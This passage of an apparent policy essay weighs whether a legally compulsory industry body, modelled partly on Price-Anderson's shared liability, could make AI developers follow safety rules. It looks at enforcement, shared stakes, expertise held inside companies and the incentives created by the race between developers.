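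The agency's power to act on its own replaces the shared stake. In the earlier model, firms accept rules only if fewer accidents are worth more to them than the cost of care. When membership is compulsory, a firm that would lose from the rules has to follow them anyway, if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by cheating. Its competitors don't have to vote to punish it. The laboratory games on supervised bodies suggest that the agency still has to see how strictly the body enforces its rules.

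Price-Anderson compels reactor owners to pay for one another's accidents as a condition of their licences. If a law can impose a shared stake on AI developers, it can also impose safety rules directly, which is simpler and doesn't bankrupt a careful company for a careless one's mistake. A shared stake works better when officials don't know what the rules should be, since developers may know better than any agency which of their competitors' practices are dangerous.

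A compulsory body can make its members pay and obey even if premise 1, that an accident harms every firm, is false. It doesn't need numerous firms either, because the agency can penalise one developer out of five without relying on the other four. The main part of the original argument that remains is that developers that would suffer from a competitor's accident have more reason to lend the body good engineers and to report what they know about one another. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, so this could make a large difference to how well the rules work.

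Legal compulsion doesn't help with premise 3, that the technology is stable enough for lasting rules. A statute can force developers to submit to a test, but it can't make the test reliable. It also leaves the reward for winning the race in place. A leading developer that would have refused to join a voluntary body can try to block the law. Companies would have more reason to support the law if they expected to share the damage from an accident.
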